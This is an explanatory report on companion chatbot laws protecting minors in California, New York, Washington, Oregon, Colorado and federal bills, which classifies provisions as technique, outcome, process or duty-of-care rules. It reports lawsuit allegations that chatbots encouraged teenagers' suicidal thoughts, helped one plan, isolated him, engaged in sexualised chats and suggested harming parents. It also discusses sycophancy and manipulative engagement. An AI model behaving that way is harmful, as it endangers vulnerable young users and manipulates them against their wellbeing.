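# Companion Chatbot Laws and Minors: Mandated Techniques or Measurable Outcomes

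## What companion chatbots are, and four ways to write a safety rule

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user across many interactions. People use these chatbots for friendship, romance, mentoring or emotional support. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi market them for those purposes, usually with a personality and appearance that the user can adjust. People can also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Since 2025, US states and several countries have passed laws on companion chatbots, mostly to protect minors. Some provisions require a specific safeguard, such as a regular reminder that the bot is not human, while others name a result that the company must avoid and let it choose the method. Legislators, companies and child-safety groups disagree about which form protects children better.

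Teenagers use companion chatbots in large numbers, though surveys differ on the figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a legislative analysis, reports that roughly half of teens use them, with 24% doing so at least weekly and 11% daily. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, found in July 2025 that 72% of teens had tried one and over half used them regularly, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The committee's analysis also quotes research on the benefits to users, including comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement. The same research warns that a companion that requires nothing in return could crowd out human relationships, particularly for people still learning how to have them.

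### What California counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that works in natural language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Under the statute, anthropomorphic features (traits that make software seem like a person) and the ability to keep a relationship going over several conversations help make a system capable of this. An operator is anyone who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in the state, whether or not they built the underlying model.

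The most important word in SB 243's definition is "capable". California's second chatbot statute, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps that definition. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that a system can meet it without having been designed for companionship. The system only has to be able to recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when the user prompts it to, so the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly committee is more direct and names ChatGPT and Gemini. It observes that many general assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree.

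SB 243's exclusions do not obviously exempt general-purpose assistants. The law excludes bots "used only" for customer service, productivity and similar business purposes. It also excludes video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects outside the game, such as self-harm or sex, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response. An assistant that helps a student with an essay and later discusses a break-up fits none of these exclusions. The definition is broad enough that a homework tool with a memory may be subject to duties that legislators wrote with virtual girlfriends in mind. But a definition based on marketing would not have covered the chatbot involved in one of the two deaths behind much of the legislation.

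### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose service lets users create and talk to personas based on real or fictional people. The suit alleged that the service contributed to his death after he had sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects chatbot output. Other families also sued. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

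In October 2025, as the lawsuits mounted, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the company, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case, and that the defendants also settled four others. Google had rehired the founders in 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The parties disclosed no terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

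Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for help with homework, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group involved in the family's case. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that over several months the chatbot validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him to plan, and drew him away from people who might have supported him. They also allege that OpenAI's design choices put engagement ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that its product was responsible and argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and left out context about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

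That dispute is still open, as neither of the founding cases has yet produced a finding on whether a chatbot caused a death. California's courts have coordinated the suits over GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT, in a single San Francisco proceeding, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases as of 1 December 2026.

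California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines filed suit. It mainly requires operators to put certain measures in place. The governor vetoed a related bill, AB 1064, which would instead have restricted what the product could be capable of doing, by barring operators from offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours.

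### Two questions about any safety rule

Regulators of pipelines, factories and cars have long faced the same choice, but the usual labels for it are confusing. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report for the US pipeline regulator, avoids the terms "prescriptive" and "performance-based" because professionals use them inconsistently and often to imply approval or disapproval. It instead asks two questions about a rule.

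The first question is whether the rule commands a means or an end. To reduce oil in the sea, a regulator can require platforms to use a particular device for separating oil from water, or can limit the concentration of oil in what they discharge. The second question is whether the rule targets one contributor to the problem or the problem as a whole. Hundreds of US vehicle safety standards deal separately with factors in road deaths, such as lighting, braking and stability. Fuel economy rules instead set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, and the manufacturer decides whether to change the weight, the engine or the mix of cars it sells.

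Crossing the two questions gives four types of rule, shown here with the National Academies' own industrial examples.

| | Commands a means | Commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets one part of the problem** | Technique rule: install a particular type of valve | Outcome rule: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **Targets the whole problem** | Process rule: establish and carry out a safety management programme | Duty of care: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

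A technique rule requires a specific safeguard or design feature, whatever its effect. An outcome rule states a result to reach or avoid and leaves the method to the operator; regulation scholars call it a performance standard. A process rule, or management-based regulation, requires the operator to assess, document and manage its own risks. A duty of care is a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and regulators and courts decide case by case what it requires.

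The old labels are most misleading for process rules, which require a firm to take specified actions but not to reach any measured level of safety. Some professionals call these rules "performance-based" because they leave the engineering to the firm.

### One message under four rules

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot, late in a long conversation, that she wants to die.

A technique rule might require the operator to show her the number of a crisis line in the very next reply. If the number does not appear, the operator is in breach. An enforcer can easily prove this by typing one sentence into a test account and taking a screenshot, or by using the log of the real conversation. The operator complies by showing the number, whether or not she calls it. But the software must first recognise what she means. "I want to die" is easy to catch, while a remark that everyone would be better off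 without her is harder. To find out how often the software misses such remarks, an enforcer has to measure its performance, even under a technique rule.

An outcome rule could forbid the chatbot to give a minor any reply that encourages suicide or helps her plan it, without mentioning crisis lines. One such reply would be a breach or, if the legislature allowed some tolerance, a rate of such replies above the limit in an agreed test. The operator could comply by retraining the model, filtering its replies, ending the conversation or transferring the minor to a person. To prove a breach across the service, an enforcer would need a large sample of conversations, including long ones, and a standard for grading doubtful replies. For example, "I understand why you feel that way" could validate the minor's feeling or her plan. The verification cost is what operators, auditors and regulators together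 spend on settling such questions, and here it is much more than the cost of a screenshot. The rule also has a gap, because a chatbot that stops replying as soon as the minor mentions death would comply with it.

Under a process rule, the operator would have to assess before release how its chatbot might harm a child in this state, document its chosen safeguards, test them, and revise them after incidents. It would breach the rule if it skipped the assessment, failed to install a promised safeguard, or revised nothing after a run of incident reports. A bad reply to the girl would not in itself be a breach. The enforcer reads documents, interviews staff and compares the plan with what the operator does. Regulators can use such rules where outcomes are hard to measure directly, but the National Academies caution that an agency may lack the expertise to judge each firm's plan. A chatbot reviewer,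 for instance, would have to decide whether the company's test messages resemble the way distressed teenagers write.

Under a duty of care, the inquiry usually starts after the girl has been harmed. A court would ask whether the operator could have foreseen this kind of harm, whether a reasonable operator would have done more, and whether doing more would have made a difference. The evidence includes her whole chat history, internal records of what the company knew, expert testimony, and details from much of the rest of her life. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads both negligence, which concerns the company's conduct, and strict product liability, which applies to a defect in the product or its warnings even if the company was careful.

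Liability can also change behaviour in advance. The National Academies give the example of maintenance staff putting out signs on wet floors. The prospect of a claim can lead to the same precaution that a technique rule would have required. Character.AI's decision to exclude minors from open-ended chat may be another example, since Nolan notes that such changes could protect the company from further legal action.

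All four rules depend on the operator either knowing that the girl is 15 or treating every user as a possible minor. Age assurance is the general term for methods of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor.

The same conversation can comply with one type of rule and violate another. ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That figure and the parents' allegations about the rest of the chats could both be true. If they are, the chat log contains more than 100 acts of compliance under a technique rule that requires referrals, and serious breaches under an outcome rule that prohibits harmful replies.

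### Where the types run together

Real provisions are usually harder to classify. SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol for ..." suicide and self-harm content, including by referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey of early bills, describes this obligation as procedural. On paper the clause prescribes a technique, because the operator complies by having a protocol that includes the referral notice. But the protocol is only valuable if it prevents the content, and a plaintiff could argue from the words "for preventing" that a protocol that regularly fails does not qualify. If a court agreed, the clause would work much like an outcome rule.

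A ban on harmful output raises the opposite difficulty. The engineers who build the software must make it produce a harmless reply, but that reply is only the first step in what happens to the girl. The later steps are what she does that night and whether she is safe and well a month later. Similarly, the sulphur dioxide limit is meant to protect people and the environment, and the chimney reading measures an earlier stage. Calling a rule "outcome-based" is therefore not very informative unless we know which stage it regulates. How many of the later stages anyone can measure is a separate question.

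Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, warns that a rule requiring a result gives no more flexibility than one mandating a method if only one method can achieve that result. For example, a rule that every minor in crisis must have a helpline number on her screen within a minute seems to set an outcome, but the operator can meet it only by showing the number.

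A safe harbour can narrow a duty of care in much the same way. It treats an operator as compliant, or gives it a defence, if the operator has taken specified steps. An operator with cautious lawyers may take only those steps, and the general duty then becomes a technique rule for that operator.

These distinctions matter more when the technology is changing. The National Academies observe that technique rules leave firms little flexibility even when better means become available. This can cause lock-in, where an inferior method persists because a rule requires or rewards it. An outcome rule can instead be technology-forcing if it sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms must develop a new way to comply. For example, a law that forbade every harmful reply to a child would be technology-forcing until an operator could guarantee that its chatbot would never give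 one.

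## What the US state laws require

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require operators to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Ten of the twelve (all but New York and Rhode Island) add duties towards minors, usually to block sexual content, limit emotional manipulation and give parents some control.

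New York has since closed that gap with the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), or S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not offer to minors. California's second statute, Adam's Law (SB 1119), had become law on 10 September. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, said in an interview for LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that these two are the most comprehensive chatbot laws so far.

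The states do not all regulate the same products. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers a system only if its makers designed it to simulate a lasting relationship and it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that never raises the user's feelings first is probably not covered. S9051B covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes almost every chatbot. It exempts customer-service and research tools only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

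### When a user counts as a minor

SB 243 protects minors only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators little incentive to find out. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, also covers chatbots directed at minors, and Oregon's law also covers users the operator has reason to believe are minors.

The newer laws reduce that problem. Colorado's act requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Adam's Law lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that a chatbot app will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system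 passes to it. Browsers may not supply one, in which case the operator must meet a separate standard. Under rules that California's attorney general has proposed for that standard, operators could use facial age estimation or identity documents but could not rely on a user's own statement of age.

S9051B bans the twelve features for every user until the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so a New York adult who declines every method will get the children's version. An operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor, unless other state rules on age assurance are in effect. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

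### Reminders and referrals

The simplest technique rules concern reminders. California's SB 243 requires a notice to known minors "at least every three hours" of continuing interaction, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Oregon requires much the same message at the same interval. Washington's HB 2225 requires a notice to minors at the start of an interaction and at least every hour, and to adults every three hours. Washington's notice must disclose that the chatbot is artificial but does not have to suggest a break.

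Colorado is more flexible. A fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) describes a duty to disclose "persistently, repetitively, or responsively" to minors that they are interacting with AI. A permanent on-screen label would presumably satisfy this duty without timed reminders. The intervals in the other states are easy to time, but the statutes do not define continuous interaction, so it is unclear whether the interval restarts when a teenager puts her phone down for twenty minutes.

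California will drop its three-hour rule on 1 January 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and the chaptered text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets no later date for the deletion, so it takes effect with the rest of the statute. The replacement duties begin on 1 July. For the six months in between, California's chatbot statutes will not require operators to remind minors to take breaks, or to take measures to protect them from sexually explicit images and suggestions. Operators must still maintain SB 243's crisis protocol and tell anyone who might reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person that it is AI. From July, they must repeat the AI notice to children "periodically during extended interactions", but the law does not specify an interval.

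Crisis referrals are also techniques, and New York's first law requires them. Since 5 November 2025, operators there have had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and promptly direct the user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. WSKG (2025) reported that operators would be fined for failing to issue the hotline notice, and that the fines would go to a state suicide prevention fund. Assemblymember Alex Bores compared the duty to the mandatory reporting required of some human professionals.

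Oregon requires the chatbot's referral to include the name, contact information and hyperlink of the 988 lifeline, the US suicide and crisis line. The chatbot may instead refer users it identifies as under 25 to a youth peer-support line. Washington's HB 2225 extends detection to eating disorders and allows either an automated response or one involving a person.

Adam's Law goes further when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must then alert a parent, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline, or do both. It can choose the parental alert only if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the alert would not itself put the child at risk of serious harm. It must send the alert as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so. An operator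 that offers the helpline connection has no duty to alert a parent at this stage. If an operator knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable.

The operator must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years after such an alert, death or injury.

### Limits on time and memory

Reminders leave the minor free to carry on talking. Adam's Law instead sets four defaults, in the text that CalMatters reproduces, and only a parent can change them:

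- a single continuous session lasts no more than one hour
- total chatting time is no more than two hours a day
- push notifications are off
- persistent conversational memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, is off

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old has the same daily limit as a 12-year-old. The two-hour limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls, but a teenager who reaches it can continue on a rival's service.

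Under an exception to the memory rule, an operator can leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if its controls provide "effective guardrails" against the gradual weakening of its safety measures. Examples include controls that stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk on high-risk topics, and limits on conversations with many turns. The exception makes a rule about technique depend partly on a result, because the controls must work, but the statute includes no test of whether they do.

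The New York State Senate took a stricter approach to memory in S9051B, which bars the use of information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The session limit can apply well before twelve hours have passed, because a user who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have started a new session.

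This could interfere with the care that other provisions are meant to ensure. Suppose the 15-year-old who told a chatbot that she wanted to die returns the next evening and asks how many painkillers are safe to take. A chatbot that could use the earlier conversation would have strong reason to be cautious. California excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory. S9051B has no such exclusion, although it leaves New York's 2025 crisis law intact and an operator could argue that the crisis duty takes priority. The attorney general can make rules under S9051B, and settling the question that way would be safer than leaving it to a court.

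### Prohibited replies

Most of S9051B consists of outcome rules, although it describes its targets as "design features". A feature is unsafe because of the output it generates. The statute prohibits replies to minors that do any of the following:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or an authority figure's role
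- express the chatbot's personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user, or ask unsolicited questions about the user's feelings
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or a refusal to seek help
- contain or facilitate sexually explicit material

It also bars features that deceive minors about whether the chatbot is a machine or that put engagement ahead of safety guardrails. The attorney general can ban other features by regulation.

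The prohibition applies "at any point" in an interaction and has no exception for an operator that took reasonable care. On a strict reading, one prohibited reply is a breach. An operator might argue that a single stray reply is not a design feature. No court has considered the question, because the statute does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Several categories of prohibited behavior are very broad. Gluck questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The ban on personal opinions covers both prompted and unprompted outputs, so if a student asks which of two opening sentences is better, "I prefer the second" appears to be unlawful, while "the second is clearer" may be lawful. The law also prohibits a chatbot from suggesting that it is a fictional human character,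 as it does when it plays Juliet to help a pupil rehearse a scene. These examples seem far from the harms that prompted the legislation.

Adam's Law has fourteen content limits. Many overlap with New York's, including those on encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious and expressing romantic interest. Others concern medical diagnosis, advertising, requests for gifts, and encouragement to evade parental controls. Unlike New York's, Adam's Law requires operators to take "reasonable measures to prevent" these replies. A bad reply is evidence of a breach, but an operator that had trained, filtered and tested its chatbot carefully could still have complied.

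Washington also uses reasonable measures. The Washington State Legislature requires them against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to enter or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, and gives eight examples:

- prompting the minor to return for emotional support or companionship
- giving excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic relationship
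- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user tries to leave
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

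Small differences in wording change what an enforcer must prove, as the rules on flattery show. New York bars outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", so a transcript might be enough. California limits praise "disproportionate to the context", so an enforcer must judge the conversation and also examine the operator's preventive measures. Washington gives the example of praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and Oregon targets systems of rewards or affirmations whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. In those two states, an enforcer may need internal documents showing what the operator was trying to achieve. An operator whose chatbot flatters users as an unintended result of training could have a defence there that it would lack in New York.

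Tobey and colleagues quote Colorado's act as requiring "technically feasible measures" against specified sexual content, but only "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". The official summary applies the feasibility standard to both, but the act's wording should prevail. On the ordinary meaning of the words, an operator can argue that a better measure would be unreasonably expensive, but expense does not make a measure technically infeasible. The stricter feasibility standard could therefore oblige operators to adopt better filters as they appear, though it could also require very little if no available filter worked well.

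Connecticut's law instead depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing, as California's vetoed AB 1064 would have done.

### Protocols and clinical judgement

Crisis protocol requirements cover both technique and process, most clearly in Oregon. An operator's protocol there must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts or intent, and must prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the referral, the operator must "use clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides additional intervention.

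Under this clause, a phone number may not be enough, and the operator chooses the next step, which could be a safety plan, a transfer to a person or an end to the conversation. But Oregon names no professional body or guideline as the source of best practice. An enforcer would have to find out which clinicians the operator consulted, what they recommended and whether the chatbot followed their advice, none of which a poor outcome for the user would establish.

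Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and SB 243 contains the same phrase, although Tobey and colleagues identify Hawaii's requirement as the only other reference, even an indirect one, to clinical practice. The phrase does not require a particular screening method, but an operator that relied on a short list of keywords might struggle to show that its method is evidence-based.

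Adam's Law adds pre-release risk assessments and independent audits, the most developed process rules in any of these statutes. It also has a smaller duty: by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, an operator must test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to ensure that participants can find and use the safety features. Few other provisions require an operator to observe the people the law is meant to protect. The statute does not specify what share of participants must succeed.

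### No general duty of care

California came close to enacting a general duty. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor", according to the official digest, which CalMatters preserves. This duty would have applied to harms the drafters had not thought to list. The enacted statute omits it, so anyone who relies on a summary of the earlier version will overstate the law.

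The surviving requirement is narrower. Operators must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any child safety risk they identify in their own risk assessment. This resembles a duty of care, but the clause does not require operators to mitigate risks they fail to identify, though they might still be liable for an inadequate assessment.

Ordinary negligence law still applies. The duties in both California statutes add to those under other law, and Oregon's act similarly preserves an operator's other duties. HB 2225 and S9051B contain no safe harbour that would protect a compliant operator from a claim like the Raines'. Compliance might help an operator argue that it behaved reasonably, but these statutes do not guarantee that the argument will succeed.

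The phrase "reasonable measures" also gives the content limits some of the flexibility of a duty of care. Its meaning will depend on what courts and attorneys general expect, and Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules to explain the state's version.

### The provisions by type

The table classes a provision as a qualified outcome rule if it requires reasonable or feasible measures to prevent a specified kind of reply, because such a provision identifies the result to avoid and leaves the method open. Dates come from the statutes where available. Oregon's enrolled text includes no date, so the table uses 1 January 2027, the date given in *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026) on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

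| Provision | Statute | Type of rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral and regular AI notices | New York's 2025 law | Technique | 5 November 2025 |
| Three-hour break and AI reminder for known minors | SB 243 | Technique | 1 January 2026, until 1 January 2027 |
| Crisis protocol with referral | SB 243 | Technique, with a preventive aim | 1 January 2026 |
| Hourly AI notice for minors | Washington HB 2225 | Technique | 1 January 2027 |
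| Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement | Washington HB 2225 | Qualified outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| 988 referral; three-hour break reminder for minors | Oregon SB 1546 | Technique | 1 January 2027 |
| "Clinical best practices" for further intervention | Oregon SB 1546 | Process | 1 January 2027 |
| Reasonable measures against reward systems and guilt-inducing messages | Oregon SB 1546 | Qualified outcome | 1 January 2027 |
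| No points or rewards to encourage minors' engagement | Colorado HB 26-1263 | Technique (a banned feature) | 1 January 2027 |
| "Technically feasible" measures against sexual content | Colorado HB 26-1263 | Qualified outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| "Reasonable" measures against simulated emotional dependence | Colorado HB 26-1263 | Qualified outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| Limit on using personal information from earlier sessions or over twelve hours old | New York S9051B | Technique | 1 January 2027 |
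| Bans on flattery, claimed emotions, encouragement of self-harm and other outputs | New York S9051B | Outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| Time, memory and notification defaults | Adam's Law | Technique | 1 July 2027 |
| Parent alert or direct helpline access | Adam's Law | Technique | 1 July 2027 |
| Reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of reply | Adam's Law | Qualified outcome | 1 July 2027 |
| Risk assessments; independent audits | Adam's Law | Process | 1 July 2027; first audits due by 1 January 2029 |
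| Reasonable mitigation of identified risks | Adam's Law | Limited duty of care | 1 July 2027 |

New York's first law and most of SB 243 mandate techniques, but the 2026 statutes combine techniques with limits on what a chatbot may produce, so the common description of these laws as technique mandates is out of date. California has also added substantial process rules.

### No limit on failures or harms

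None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how often a chatbot may fail or how much harm its users may suffer. Such a limit might cap the number of harmful replies in 10,000 test conversations, or require a protocol to detect a stated share of suicidal messages. SB 243, Adam's Law, S9051B, HB 2225 and Oregon's act contain no such limit. Colorado's official summary mentions none, and Tobey and colleagues describe none in the twelve laws they compared.

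The statutes also set numbers for the time between reminders, the length of a session, the age of stored information and the size of penalties. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in a year, and SB 243 will require annual reports to a state office, but the laws set no target for those counts. An operator whose protocol missed half of all suicidal messages could comply with the reporting duty by publishing an accurate total, though it might breach another provision.

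S9051B's bans could be read as allowing no violations, but the statute has no agreed test, sample size or error allowance. The attorney general would have to prove violations one by one or show that a design regularly produces them. For the qualified outcome rules, courts will have to decide what failure rate is compatible with reasonable measures, and different courts may accept different rates.

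The laws set different penalties for violations. SB 243 and Oregon's act let an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its state's consumer protection law. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue for their losses, but emotional harm must involve serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

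S9051B allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and other remedies, including the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. It does not define a violation. If one unsafe feature produces 10,000 prohibited replies, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $250 million, depending on whether a court counts the feature or the replies.

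## National rules and bills in Congress

None of the companion chatbot bills in Congress had passed both chambers by 5 August 2026, when the Senate Commerce Committee voted on several of them. Unless one becomes law, the state statutes are the main American rules. Of the leading federal bills, the GUARD Act would bar minors from using companion chatbots, while the CHATBOT Act would allow it under a parent's supervision. China's national rules, which took effect in July 2026, ban some kinds of companion chatbot for minors and require parental controls on the rest.

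| Bill | Main provisions on minors | Type of rule | Latest step by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age verification; no access to AI companions; offences for sexual content and inducing suicide | Technique, with some outcome rules | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts; protective default settings; reasonable efforts against obscene content and help with suicide | Technique and qualified outcome | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
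| CHAT Act 2.0 | Tiers of chatbot; parental safeguards; no encouragement of self-harm or romantic interaction | Technique and outcome | Senators introduced it in July 2026 |
| KIDS Act, including SAFE BOTS | Crisis referrals, within a wider online safety package | Mainly technique | House passed it on 29 June 2026 |

### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the law firm Covington (2026) reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. The original bill required accounts and age checks for every chatbot. The committee's amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires them only for an "AI companion". It defines this as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, either by showing persistent affection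 or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

This definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, so a general assistant that talks like a close friend could count as an AI companion whatever its maker calls it. The maker could avoid the ban by training the assistant to be less intimate, which may be what some of the bill's supporters want. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that the definition could also cover a customer-service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated caller. The bill excludes tools that give only contextual replies and cannot discuss subjects outside a narrow purpose. That should protect simple service bots, but perhaps not one built on a general model that will discuss any subject.

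The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when signing up, and operators would have to repeat the check periodically. The check would have to establish adulthood "with reasonable certainty" and could not rely solely on a birth date or the user's own statement. Operators could use a government identity document, or age information from a bank, phone or app-store account if that information came from verified identification.

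EFF objects that these methods still tie access to a person's real-world identity, and that many Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank. The bill is somewhat more flexible than EFF suggests, because it also permits any other "commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult". Software that estimates age from a face might qualify, though it may have difficulty distinguishing a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old with reasonable certainty.

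The ban has no exception for parental consent. EFF gives the examples of a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise social interaction, and a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. Under the amended bill, neither family could authorise the child to use a chatbot that met the definition.

The committee also weakened the bill's requirement that every chatbot disclose that it is not human. The original required this disclosure at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, but the amended version requires it only at the start. Washington's hourly notice for minors is stricter. The amended bill still requires chatbots to repeat "at reasonably regular intervals" that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

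The bill's criminal offences would apply to all chatbots, including general assistants. One offence would be making a chatbot publicly available knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide or injure themselves. A similar offence covers sexually explicit interactions with minors. These are outcome rules, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the operator knew or recklessly ignored as well as what the chatbot did.

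The original suicide offence used the words "encourages, promotes, or coerces" and protected users of any age. Under the amended wording, a prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot's replies amounted to soliciting or inducing suicide. The change matters for allegations like those of Adam Raine's parents, who say ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts.

Each offence carries a fine of up to $250,000, and each breach of the age-check, notice or access rules carries a civil penalty of up to the same amount. Both maximums were $100,000 in the original version. EFF expects the higher penalties to lead small developers to block young users or disable conversational features even where the law might not require it. The US attorney general could issue regulations but could not add any requirement that the statute does not expressly authorise. If researchers later found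 a better safeguard than an age check, Congress would probably have to pass another law before the government could require it.

### Parental control and tiers of chatbot

The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would leave more of the decision to families. It would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control a child's use of a chatbot and consent to a teenager's, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would also have to set design features to their most protective setting by default. The protection this gives depends on which settings a company has to offer. Adam's Law in California avoids this problem for session length by fixing the default at one hour.

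The CHATBOT Act also requires reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene content or "materially assisting suicide". Explaining a method would presumably count as material assistance. It is less clear whether agreeing with a teenager that nobody would miss her would count, though New York's ban on promoting suicide might cover it. Senator John Curtis's office says the committee added provisions from his own bill, including a duty to remind users regularly and clearly that they are interacting with AI.

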